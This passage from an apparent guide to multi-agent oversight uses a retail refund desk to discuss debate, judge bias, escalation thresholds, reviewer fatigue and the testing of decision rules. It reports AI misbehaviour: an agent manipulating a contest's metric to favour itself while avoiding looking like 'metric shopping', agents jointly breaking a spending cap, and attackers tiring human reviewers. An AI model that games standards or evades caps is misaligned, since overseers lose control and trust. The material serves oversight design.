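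One compromise is a typed decision model, which reads ordinary text but returns only a probability for each permitted answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared eight of these models with seven language-model judges. Six of the eight gave the same verdict more than 99.7% of the time when sent the same prompt twice, compared with 91% to 98% for the 2026 language models. The typed models also cost about one thirty-seventh as much, but irrelevant details influenced them more.

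### Debating before a judge

An adjudicator may know less about a case than the agents who argue it. In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two agents argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. The idea rests on the claim that telling a convincing lie is harder than refuting one. The proposal left open whether people could follow such debates.

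A debater who persuades the judge wins, even if the debater's answer is wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a cooperative alternative to debate on 620 difficult questions where two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. In the debates, each model had to defend its first answer for five rounds. In the alternative, the models looked for the crux, the premise or step they disagreed on, and either could adopt the other's answer. A much weaker model then gave the verdict.

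The judge was right 62.1% of the time after collaboration and 49.2% after debate. One of the two answers was always right, so random guessing would have done about as well as debate. The judge did better than after debate, at 57.0%, even when reading separate statements from two models that had exchanged no messages.

The judge contributed little to the 62.1%, however. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o mini, accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. Nearly all its mistakes therefore came from what Jiang and colleagues call agreement traps, in which both models settle on the wrong answer. On the hardest questions, the judges reached the right answer about 38% of the time after one pair of models collaborated, compared with 57% when the same pair gave separate statements. The stronger model in each pair scored 64.6% alone, so a designer who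 knows which model is stronger would do better to ask that model alone. Debate was also about three points ahead when the judges were stronger, though all these results come from models that are no longer current.

Collaboration also assumes that both sides want the right answer. A task agent and a safety agent have different goals, so if one gives in, that is weak evidence about the customer. They could still use the method to find their crux, which is whether the writer owns the account, and then leave the ruling to the adjudicator.

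### Biased judges

Some model judges favor an answer because of where it appears. When Lukassen and colleagues swapped the order of two answers, two judges from 2024 changed 37% and 21% of their verdicts beyond what chance would explain. The bias was smaller in five judges from 2026, which changed at most 6%, but all eight typed decision models had it. A panel of older open-weight models also had the bias, reversing 55.4% of its verdicts in *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026).

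In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with headings and bullet points. On a sample of 30 pairs, four of the models chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human readers. An agent that submits bullet points may therefore have an advantage over one that writes paragraphs.

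A claim of authority can also sway a model. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026), three models reversed their answers 4 to 6 percentage points more often when the same two-sentence argument was attributed to an "expert" rather than an anonymous source. But signs of authority can backfire. Adding an invented citation to the better of two answers lowered a typical typed decision model's accuracy from 66% to 41%.

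The hardest bias to remove is a judge's preference for its own model. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions and then rank all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The preference for answers from the judge's own model family was similar, though that figure includes the judge's own answers. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, so hiding them does not solve the problem.

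Awuni and colleagues found that judges from four older families supported their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more than other judges did. *Play Favorites* (2025) found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Llama judges also had the smallest bias of the four families in the newer study.

These studies mostly compare answers to questions, so their percentages won't apply to refund disputes, but the precautions are easy to take. Both agents should fill in the same plain form, without titles such as "fraud expert". The adjudicator should hear the case twice, with the order of the two sides reversed, and leave it undecided if the rulings differ. If the task agent runs on a GPT model and the safety agent on a Claude model, the adjudicator should use a model from another family. Soumik found that combining order reversal with a scoring guide and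 step-by-step reasoning raised agreement with human choices by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4, 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and smaller amounts for the other models.

### Who chooses the standard

Even an unbiased judge will favor one side if that side chose the standard. Some of Anthropic's Mythos 5 agents held a contest to decide the backend's language, based on how well the program performed in each one. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, had reasoned that Rust would probably win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping".

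The backend's owner might have cared more about which language the staff could maintain than about performance, even if the contest measured performance fairly. At the refund desk, the task agent could propose customer satisfaction as the standard, and the safety agent could propose fraud losses. Both measures sound reasonable, but choosing either one largely decides the outcome in advance.

In another Anthropic experiment, the researchers, not the agents, chose the standard. Forty-five agents searched open-source software for security flaws and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter then decided whether each flaw was new and valid, as the researchers required. The retailer should likewise write the standard itself and store it where no agent in the dispute can edit it.

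### Ruling on the coffee machine

Suppose the retailer has written these rules:

1. Pay only if the chance of harm is below 2%.
2. Before refusing, obtain any evidence that could change the result and would arrive within a day.
3. Send money only to a destination that the refund policy lists.
4. Pass on any question these rules don't answer, and any objection to the rules themselves.

Under rule 2, the adjudicator has the code sent, and the customer enters it correctly. With the rates assumed earlier, the chance of harm is now 0.9%. The adjudicator issues this decision:

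| Question | Ruling | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Does the writer own the account? | Yes, with enough certainty to pay | The correct code lowers the chance of harm below 2% |
| Can the money go to the new card? | No | The policy lists only the original payment method and an existing gift card |
| What happens next? | Offer $240 on the old gift card | The policy permits it, and the customer's identity is no longer in doubt |

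The customer's nine good years do not affect the second ruling. If the customer refuses the gift card, the adjudicator asks whoever is responsible for the policy whether a new card is acceptable when the old one is closed.

Now suppose the phone number on file no longer works, so nobody can confirm the customer's identity within a day. The chance of harm stays at about 14%, and rule 1 requires a refusal. The task agent objects that losing a nine-year customer would cost the retailer far more than the usual 2 units for a false block, and it may be right. If the loss were 40 units, paying would be worthwhile at any chance of harm below about 29%.

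The adjudicator can check that arithmetic and confirm the customer's history, but it has no authority to decide how much fraud the retailer should risk to keep a good customer. If it assigned a higher cost to a false block whenever a customer seemed valuable, thieves would look for old accounts to hijack. It therefore keeps the payment on hold and asks a person whether wrongly refusing this customer would cost the retailer more than about 16 units.

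## Escalating to a person

In the coffee machine case, a person has the authority, which the adjudicator lacks, to decide how much fraud the retailer should risk to keep a good customer. But each review costs 1 unit, and a person who receives too many disputes will start approving them without reading them. The designer therefore has to choose which disputes to send to a person.

### Disputes that agents can't settle

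Some disputes need a person, however confident the agents are. If the customer refuses the gift card and the policy doesn't mention closed cards, a person has to extend the policy because no agent has the authority to do so. Agents also lack the authority to make value judgments, such as how many honest customers the retailer should turn away to stop one thief.

Irreversibility is a weaker reason for involving a person. The refund desk makes hundreds of payments a day that it couldn't easily get back, and nearly all of them are fine. A person should approve an irreversible step if it could do far more damage than an ordinary refund, for example by sending out thousands of customers' records.

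In the remaining disputes, the agents are unsure whether a proposal is harmful. A person might find out by calling the customer, so escalating makes sense if the answer is worth the reviewer's time.

### The escalation threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a simple rule for this. Suppose an agent's decision is right with probability p. Acting on it costs nothing if it is right and an error cost c_w if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_w. Asking a person costs c_ℓ, the price of a review, whether or not the agent was right. The agent should therefore escalate when

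c_ℓ < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_ℓ ÷ c_w

At the refund desk, a review costs 1 unit and a missed harm costs 100, so the system should pay without asking a person only if it is at least 99% sure (1 − 1/100) that the payment is harmless.

Without a safety agent, the system has no information about a typical proposal except that 98% of proposals are harmless. That rate is just below the threshold, so all 1,000 proposals a day would go to a person. If the person never made a mistake, the retailer would lose 1,000 units a day on reviews, half of what it loses with no check.

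A safety agent makes most of those reviews unnecessary. It passes 933 proposals, of which 2 are harmful (0.2%), so the system can pay them without human review. A person needs to review only the 67 it flags, of which 18 are harmful (27%).

The rule assumes one kind of error, but the refund desk can also wrongly block an honest customer. If q is the chance that a proposal is harmful, paying costs 100q on average, blocking costs 2 × (1 − q), and a review costs 1. A review is cheapest when q is between 1% and 50%. When both agents flag a proposal, the chance of harm is 69%, so the system should block it without asking anyone. When only the safety agent flags it, the chance is 14%, so a person should review it.

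The threshold also rises with the possible damage. If a mistaken release of customer records did 10,000 units of damage, the system would have to be 99.99% sure before acting alone. Few agents could justify that much confidence, so in practice a person would have to approve every such release.

All of this depends on p being accurate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a systematic error in the agent's confidence shifts its threshold by the same amount, and that the expected cost rises with the size of the error. At the refund desk, an agent that overestimated its confidence by two points would treat the typical proposal as certain to be harmless. It would pay all 1,000 proposed refunds and lose 2,000 units a day instead of 1,000.

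### When models choose to ask

When models choose their own threshold for escalating, the thresholds vary widely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had eight models predict real human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. Each prompt included a hint and its reliability, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

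| Model | Accuracy at which it escalated half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% |

A figure over 100% means that, by the researchers' estimate, the model would escalate more than half the time even if it were certain to be right. The estimates come from straight lines fitted to uneven data, so small differences mean little. The prompts in this test didn't mention any costs, so no model's threshold was wrong. But a retailer that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see its agent escalate far less often without anyone deciding that it should.

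The models also tended to overestimate their own accuracy. Their estimates, inferred from how often they escalated without a hint, averaged between 76% and 97%, depending on the model, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. A model's confidence didn't predict its threshold for escalating. Mixtral 8x7B was the most confident of the eight but still one of the most inclined to escalate.

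Telling a model the penalties for errors and reviews helped most when it also reasoned before answering. The penalty for an error was four times that for a review, so the right threshold was 75%. Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice 62.0% of the time with no help, 63.9% when told the penalties, and 78.8% when it also reasoned at length. For GPT-5-mini, the same steps raised the figure from 64.7% to 75.8% and then 87.1%.

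Training worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of how to read the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of a review. The model then chose correctly in almost every test, including those on film recommendations, which its training examples did not cover.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the prompt contained every number the model needed. When the researchers removed the hint, the model made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and used it in the calculation. At the four-to-one cost ratio, its share of correct choices fell to between 48% and 68%. The training taught it to apply the threshold, which ordinary code can do, but not to estimate how likely it was to be right. The retailer should measure from past cases how often each kind of proposal turns out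 to be harmful, and have the policy gate compare that rate with the threshold.

Code can't handle the escalation when the agent itself has to notice that something is missing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests that skill on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, three to five necessary facts are missing or confused, and the agent has a tool for asking a simulated person. About a fifth of the 1,131 gaps are contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern California schools that names schools in the south.

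With all the facts, the four models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to ask for missing facts, they solved 5% to 39%. They filled 14% to 61% of these gaps in the database tasks and 24% to 36% in the programming tasks. The pass rates exaggerate the problem because one unfilled gap was enough to fail a task, but even the best model left more than a third of the gaps unfilled.

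The models also had different problems with asking. The two GPT models seldom asked, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many database questions that were too broad to get an answer. All four models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better. Training a smaller model to ask well improved its questions and its results, and the gains carried over from one kind of task to the other. Until a retailer has tested its own agents, it should have the gate escalate disputes instead of relying on an agent to ask.

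### How good the reviewer has to be

If the reviewer is perfect, sending the safety agent's 67 flags to a person is better than letting its veto stand. The two missed harms still add 200 units of loss and the reviews add 67, for a total of 267, compared with 298 under the veto. Reviewing everything that either agent flags lowers the total to 241, with 80 units from the 0.8 harmful proposals that neither agent flags and 161 from the reviews.

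But reviewing the safety agent's flags saves at most 31 units a day, less than a third of the cost of one missed harm. Those flags include 18 harmful proposals, and a reviewer would have to catch at least 98.3% of them to do as well as the veto. In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, paid testers caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands. A refund reviewer should do much better, because those testers had no objection from a safety agent to warn them, but reaching 98.3% would take a very large improvement.

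Reviewers also get tired. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance that a person catches a harmful action:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews the person has done, including the current one, and C is the number they can do before they start to tire. After C reviews, each further review lowers reliability by the slope until it reaches the floor, r_min. Turan uses a slope of 0.02 and a floor of 0.2. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches every harmful action in the first 50 reviews, 98% at the 51st, 80% at the 60th, and 20% from the 90th onward.

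Turan chose the numbers in this simulation without measuring real reviewers. To apply it to the refund desk, suppose one person does all the reviews, starts fresh each morning, and sees the harmful proposals spread evenly through the day. A tired reviewer approves too many proposals but never blocks an honest customer.

For the safety agent's 67 flags, only the last 17 reviews are affected. The chance of a miss rises by 2 percentage points with each of those reviews, from 2% to 34%. These chances add up to 3.06, an average of 4.6% over all 67 reviews. The reviewer therefore misses 4.6% of the 18 harmful proposals, or 0.82 a day, which adds 82 units to the 267, for a total of about 349.

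For the 161 flags from either agent, the reviewer's average chance of a miss is 45.5%, which is the sum of the miss probabilities (73.4) divided by 161.3 reviews. Reviews 51 to 90 contribute 16.4 to that sum, and the 71.3 reviews after them, each with an 80% chance of a miss, contribute 57.0. At the average rate, the reviewer misses 8.74 of the 19.2 harmful proposals, which adds 874 units to the 241, for a total of about 1,115.

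| What the person reviews | Reviews a day | Loss with a perfect reviewer | Loss with a tiring reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (safety veto) | 0 | 298 | 298 |
| Proposals only the safety agent flags | 51 | 261 | 262 |
| All the safety agent's flags | 67 | 267 | 349 |
| Flags from either agent | 161 | 241 | 1,115 |
| Every proposal | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,489 |

In the second row, the system blocks the 16 or so proposals that both agents flag, in line with the cost comparison above. This keeps the reviewer almost within capacity. Reviewing every proposal costs more than having no check, because the retailer pays for 1,000 reviews and the reviewer spends most of the day approving everything.

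More reviewers would also help. If three people shared the 161 reviews, each would do about 54, and the loss would fall to about 248. The right number of escalations depends on how many reviewers are on duty, so broadening the escalation rule without adding reviewers may make the system less safe.

Turan found a similar pattern in simulations with 125 actions by coding agents. With a capacity of 50, escalating every action let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while escalating 72% of actions let 22% through. As Turan acknowledges, this result follows directly from assuming that reviewers tire. Turan also excludes problems such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, so a company can measure whether the person or the software predicts it better. Refund fraud is partly like that, and the retailer should make the same measurement, although people also tire of reading refund requests.

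A thief could tire the reviewer on purpose. In another of Turan's simulations, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones, and the reviewer had a capacity of 25. The attack succeeded 40% of the time when the system escalated 88% of routine actions, and never when it escalated 26%. At the refund desk, the thief might open dozens of accounts and make small, odd-looking requests before the fraudulent one. A limit on requests per account wouldn't stop this, so the system should also alert someone when the queue is unusually long.

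### Evidence from real reviewers

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.1% of changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 36.8% in the later half. They wrote comments on the code 22% less often in the last tenth of reviews than in the first.

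Approvals of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since people write fewer comments on a change they approve than on one they criticize. The agents' code may also have improved, which would justify approving more of it, but the study didn't directly measure the code's quality.

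The retailer can guard against habit without knowing the cause. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, and having a second person check some of the decisions when one reviewer approves a long run of requests.

### Disagreement as a trigger

A simple rule is to send a case to a person whenever the agents disagree. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tested a more refined version of this rule on 1,000 online comments that people had rated for hate speech. Five copies of one model judged whether to remove each comment and gave their reasons. Each copy had a different concern, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression.

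The researchers sorted the comments by whether at least four of the five agents reached the same decision and whether their reasons were similar. They then looked at how much the human raters had disagreed, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Agents' reasons | Agents' decisions | Comments | Average disagreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Different | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
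| Similar | Same | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Same | 197 | 0.34 |

Escalating every disagreement would have sent 762 of the 1,000 comments to a person. A method that used the agents' reasons as well as the split in their votes was better at identifying the comments that people disagreed about most. Given one comment from the most contested quarter and one from the rest, it ranked the more contested comment higher 72% of the time, compared with 66% for a method that used only the vote split. The advantage disappeared when all five agents had the same instructions.

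This is a modest gain, and disagreement among people isn't the same as error by the agents. People may disagree because a comment is unclear or because some raters were careless. The reasons models give may also differ from what produced their decisions.

Still, the distinction helps in choosing what to do next. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) recommends escalating to a person when agents understand a case in the same way but reach different conclusions, because they probably differ over values. When they understand the case differently, it recommends getting more information first. For the coffee machine, that means sending the code before involving a person.

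Gathering evidence before escalating saves much of the reviewer's attention. If the adjudicator sends a code in all 67 cases the safety agent flags, with the success rates assumed earlier, most of those cases fall below a 1% chance of harm or above 50%, and the system can pay or block them without a reviewer. Only about five cases a day, in which both agents objected but the customer entered the right code, are still worth a routine review. If the reviewer is right about those five, the daily loss is about 246 units. The reviewer can spend more time on cases like the one where the customer's phone number no longer works.

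Agents can, however, agree on a wrong answer. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models decide how 1,189 bets on real events should have paid out. The models independently gave the same answer on 1,002 questions, but only 80% of those answers were right. These unanimous mistakes made up about 70% of the group's wrong answers, and a system that escalated only disagreements would have missed all of them. Similarly, in the network traffic study, most of the dangerous errors left after an override came from agents that agreed.

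The models all had the same evidence, which was sometimes incomplete. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live* that season. None of the ten articles the models received mentioned that he would, so all three wrongly answered no. At the refund desk, three agents could similarly agree to pay because none had seen the record of the email change.

Checking confidence can catch some of these errors. When Kota accepted only answers that were unanimous and highly confident, 97.87% of them were right, and they covered 47% of the questions. This filter would be useful for many purposes, but its accuracy is still below the refund desk's 99% threshold.

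Agents that talk to each other can also agree too soon. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) identified 1,053 records in which agents accepted an answer because others had accepted it, without checking it themselves. In other records, the agents appeared to agree without having resolved their original disagreement. The orchestrator should therefore escalate an unanswered objection even if the agent that raised it has dropped it.

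Reviewing the 839 proposals a day that neither agent flags would cost 839 units and prevent 80 units of harm, so the retailer is better off accepting that harm unless it finds a better way to detect the harmful proposals.

### The escalation message

A reviewer can't judge a request without being told what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, and found that users' approvals had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts typically showed the agent's command, not its effect on the user's files. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do anything. People who face hundreds of such prompts learn to approve them all.

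A message that reads only "Approve refund 48213?" would be just as unhelpful. The message should state the decision the person has to make, the effect of the action, each agent's objection in its own words, and the evidence, including what nobody could confirm. It should also list reversible options, a deadline, and what the system will do if nobody answers. Suppose the coffee machine customer would now accept the gift card, but the phone number on file no longer works. The message might look like this.

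| Part of the message | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Would wrongly refusing this customer cost us more than about 16 units? |
| Action and effect | Put $240 on the gift card on file. Whoever controls the account could spend it within minutes. |
| Safety agent's objection to paying | The email address changed three days ago, and nobody has confirmed who is writing. |
| Task agent's objection to refusing | The order is real, the machine is broken, and we could lose a customer of nine years. |
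| Advisory agent's opinion | Pay. Both earlier refunds were small and justified. |
| Evidence | Photograph, order, account history and log of the email change (attached) |
| Not confirmed | Identity. The chance of harm is about 14%. |
| Options we can undo | Keep the refund on hold and ask for another proof of identity, or order a replacement for the usual address and cancel it if the owner objects before it ships |
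| Deadline | 5 p.m. tomorrow |
| If nobody answers | Don't pay. Ask the customer for another proof of identity. |

The message to the reviewer contains only one question. It presents the objections without recommending an answer, because a tired person is likely to accept whatever the system recommends. The original records are attached in case the reviewer needs more than the summary.

The default should be whichever option has the lower expected loss on the evidence so far. With a 14% chance of harm, paying has an expected loss of 14 units and refusing about 1.7, so the refund desk should not pay. The system should choose this default before it sends the message, so that an agent can't get its way by escalating when people are less likely to reply, such as on a Friday evening.

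Going ahead unless someone objects is sometimes the better default. Kota describes UMA, a service that settles bets on prediction markets. Someone proposes a result and backs it with money, and UMA accepts the result unless someone disputes it within a set time, between two hours and two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. This works because traders with money at stake have a reason to check. The same rule could suit a small goodwill payment to a confirmed customer, but it would be a bad rule for the coffee machine refund, since the account's real owner may not know that the refund is pending.

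### Authority to decide

The person who answers must have authority over the question. A fraud analyst can decide whether an identity check is good enough, but only the owner of the refund policy can allow payments to new cards, and only someone responsible for the retailer's losses can decide how much fraud to accept. If all three questions go to whoever is on duty, that person will guess or pass them on. The message should therefore name a role and a deputy, and the gate should accept an answer only from one of them.

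Reviewers also need to be able to refuse. An employee whose manager counts refunds completed per hour has much the same mandate as the task agent and will probably side with it. A reviewer's answer should apply only to the case in the message unless the reviewer has the authority to change the policy and explicitly does so.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, will require something similar for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and can't do, notice when something goes wrong, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse its decisions, and stop it in a safe state. The article also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends.

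The EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each decision. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognizing a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum uses. For other systems, Article 14 requires oversight that fits the risk, so a system could escalate only some disputes to a person.

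The European Commission's *Article 26* separately requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A reviewer who has to clear 161 disputes a day alone arguably lacks the necessary support.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), the amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An ordinary refund desk is probably not high-risk, so the retailer could follow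 Article 14 as good advice.

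## Testing and monitoring the decision rule

A retailer's software can apply a good rule badly. If the refund desk pays a thief, the safety agent may have missed the fraud, or the gate may have allowed the refund despite the agent's objection. The payment alone doesn't show which happened, so the rule needs to be tested separately from the agents.

### Disputes with known answers

The designer tests the rule alone by replacing the agents with short scripts that give fixed answers. Chen and colleagues tested their rules for conflicting moves this way, and could run 28,800 trials because scripts take almost no compute.

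Suppose the retailer has adopted the rule that loses about 246 units a day. Under this rule, when the safety agent objects, the retailer sends a code to the phone number on file. A person decides the case if the code can't be delivered, or if the customer enters it correctly but the advisory agent also objected. The retailer sends money only to destinations listed in the refund policy.

| Test | Safety agent | Advisory agent | Other facts | Expected decision |
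|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No objection | No objection | Original card | Pay |
| 2 | No objection | Objects | Original card | Pay |
| 3 | Objects | No objection | Original card, correct code | Pay |
| 4 | Objects | No objection | Original card, wrong code | Block |
| 5 | Objects | Objects | Original card, correct code | Ask a person |
| 6 | Objects | No objection | Phone number no longer works | Ask a person |
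| 7 | Objects | No objection | New card, correct code | Refuse the card and offer the gift card |
| 8 | No answer, even after a retry | No objection | Original card | Block |
| 9 | Objects a minute after the others answer | No objection | Original card, correct code | Wait for the answer, then pay |
| 10 | As in test 5 | As in test 5 | Answers arrive in every possible order | Ask a person every time |

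Test 2 expects the refund to skip review even though the advisory agent objects, because the chance of harm is only 1.3% when no other agent objects, and this retailer would rather keep its reviewer alert than check 94 more refunds a day. The expected decisions also don't depend on whether the customer is honest. In test 3, the rule would be working as designed even if the money went to a thief who had also stolen the phone.

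Tests 8 and 9 check for the most expensive fault, a gate that releases payment after only two of the three agents have answered. Reid and colleagues recommend breaking the system in other ways, such as with malformed messages or tools that contradict each other. The tester should also attack the rule, since Jing found the reusable approvals only by running attacks.

The order of the agents' answers shouldn't affect the decision, but it can when a language model decides. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* reports that three models followed a written procedure more often when it, rather than a conflicting memory, was nearer the task in the prompt. The shifts ranged from 6 to 28 percentage points in conflicts over facts and procedures. Most of the six shifts could individually be due to chance, but all went in the same direction. Three agents' answers can be arranged in only six orders,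 so test 10 can cover them all.

### Repeating the tests

If ordinary code applies the rule, a single wrong result means there is a bug. A language model acting as adjudicator may answer differently each time, so one correct result proves little. A model that gets a case wrong 5% of the time will pass ten runs in a row about 60% of the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, the retailer needs about 300 runs without an error.

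Consistent answers aren't necessarily good ones. Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Consistent but Biased*, simulated a hospital department deciding 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. Between runs, they changed only the instructions to the chair, who made the decision, and to the chair's deputy. The other agents' reports on each patient stayed the same.

A chair with no particular personality chose immediate surgery in 57% of runs. An autocratic chair did so in 93% and an avoidant one in 2%, though surgery usually remained the eventual plan. Three runs of the same case agreed completely in 50% of cases when the chair had no particular personality, and in 85% to 90% when it was autocratic or avoidant.

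Bai and colleagues found no improvement in agreement after correcting for chance, despite the apparent gain in reliability. A chair that chose surgery 93% of the time without looking at the patient would make the same choice in all three runs in about 80% of cases (0.93³). An adjudicator that refused every refund would be perfectly consistent too, so the retailer should compare the adjudicator's rulings with the expected decisions as well as with each other.

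### Permitted payments that break a shared limit

The tests so far cover one refund at a time. But several agents can break a rule together while each stays within its own limits. *EAIR*, a framework by Ma, Shukla and colleagues (October 2026), lists 13 ways agents can jointly break organizational properties, which are conditions that should hold however many agents handle the work. Examples of these properties include a shared spending cap, the independence of reviewers, and a limit on what each person may see.

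In the main example, a company allows each customer at most $40 in credits per quarter, and each service agent can approve up to $20 alone. In one run, three payments of $15, $20 and $5 reached the cap. The billing agent saw the $40 total and paid another $10, and then the service recovery agent saw $50 and paid another $15. The customer received $65, although each payment was within the $20 limit.

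Ma and colleagues simulated five workflows, each with ten models.

| Workflow | What should hold | How often it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Five service agents compensate one customer | Credits stay within $40 a quarter | 47 of 60 runs (78.3%) |
| A reviewer investigates an outage that a powerful executive wrongly blames on a supplier | The official report follows the evidence | 24 of 120 runs blamed the supplier (20.0%) |
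| Six roles pass along a discount request that nobody has approved | The customer's email gives the right approval status | 38 of 150 runs (25.3%) |
| An assistant asks a specialist for data on an employee's behalf | The employee learns only what they may see | 70 of 90 runs (77.8%) |
| An orchestrator chooses who reviews a contract | The one reviewer with access to company policy gets it | 149 of 240 runs (62.1%) |

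When an intern made the same false claim about the supplier, reviewers accepted it in only 1.7% of runs. No model was safest in all five workflows, so changing models would not fully solve the problem.

The researchers deliberately left gaps in the workflows, so these rates are not estimates for ordinary companies. For instance, the $40 cap appeared only in a handbook, and no software enforced it. But better information alone would probably not have fixed the problem. In 33 of the 48 runs that exceeded the cap, the agent that crossed it could already see the earlier total, but it acknowledged the cap in only one.

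### Locating, repairing and retesting a failure

Ma and colleagues also tested a way to repair such failures. An auditor agent reads the record of a run, finds where the property first failed, and specifies what a repair must achieve. A second agent changes the workflow, and a third reviews the change and can send it back. The repaired workflow then runs on new cases. The repairing agent can't change the models, the task or the scoring, so it can't succeed by making the test easier.

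Of the 100 runs the auditor examined, 44 contained the failure their workflow was designed to produce, and the auditor found all 44. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and at least some of those problems were real failures of another kind. The auditor had to cite exact steps, and the steps it cited in 80 of its 81 findings were in the record. When the same model received only a simple prompt, this was true of 42 of 87 findings.

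The repair for service credits added up earlier payments at the time of each new payment and refused any credit that would exceed the cap. Across all five repaired workflows, the original failures recurred in 3 of 100 new runs, all in the discount workflow.

This evidence is promising but less conclusive than it sounds. Each workflow had only 20 new runs, so one with no failures could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%. The retests all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had broken the cap in only two of its six runs before the repair. The contract retest included only defective contracts, so a gate that refused every contract would also have passed.

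Fixing one property also left others unprotected. In some of the repaired service-credit runs, finance rejected a request, and another role then paid it under its own approval limit. The total stayed below $40, but the rejection had no effect. The refund desk's gate can prevent this by attaching each refusal to the customer's complaint instead of to one agent's request.

### Measures to watch

Tests cover only the problems that someone thought of, so once the desk is running, the retailer can watch six measures for signs of other problems. The expected values below follow from the agents' error rates and the rule tested above.

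| Measure | Expected value | What a change may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts per 1,000 actions | 161 | A rise may mean a new kind of fraud or a careless task agent. A fall is ambiguous. |
| Override rate (disputes that end in a block) | 12%, or about 20 a day | A rate near zero may mean that objections no longer have any effect. |
| Share of overrides later judged wrong | 12% | A rise means that the rule is turning away more honest customers for each thief it stops. |
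| Missed harms among undisputed actions | About 1 in 1,000 | A rise means that more fraud is getting past both agents. |
| Time to decision | Set from the first month | A rise suggests a queue. A fall may mean that someone has stopped checking. |
| Repeated disputes between the same pair | 67 a day between the task and safety agents | The same objection every day suggests a gap in the policy. |

Someone has to check a random sample of blocked refunds to find wrong overrides, because many honest customers will give up without appealing. A fast decision isn't always a good sign. In the outage workflow, reviewers facing the powerful executive looked at the least evidence and finished in 36 minutes on average, compared with 43 to 44 for the others.

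A single overall result can hide what these separate measures show. Sinishaw and colleagues logged 8,511 conflicts between robots. With two Llama models, letting copies of the model settle the conflicts was faster than using a fixed tie-break. But the copies initially disagreed in 29% and 39% of conflicts, and the teams were still slower than a simple program with no language model.

### When agents stop objecting

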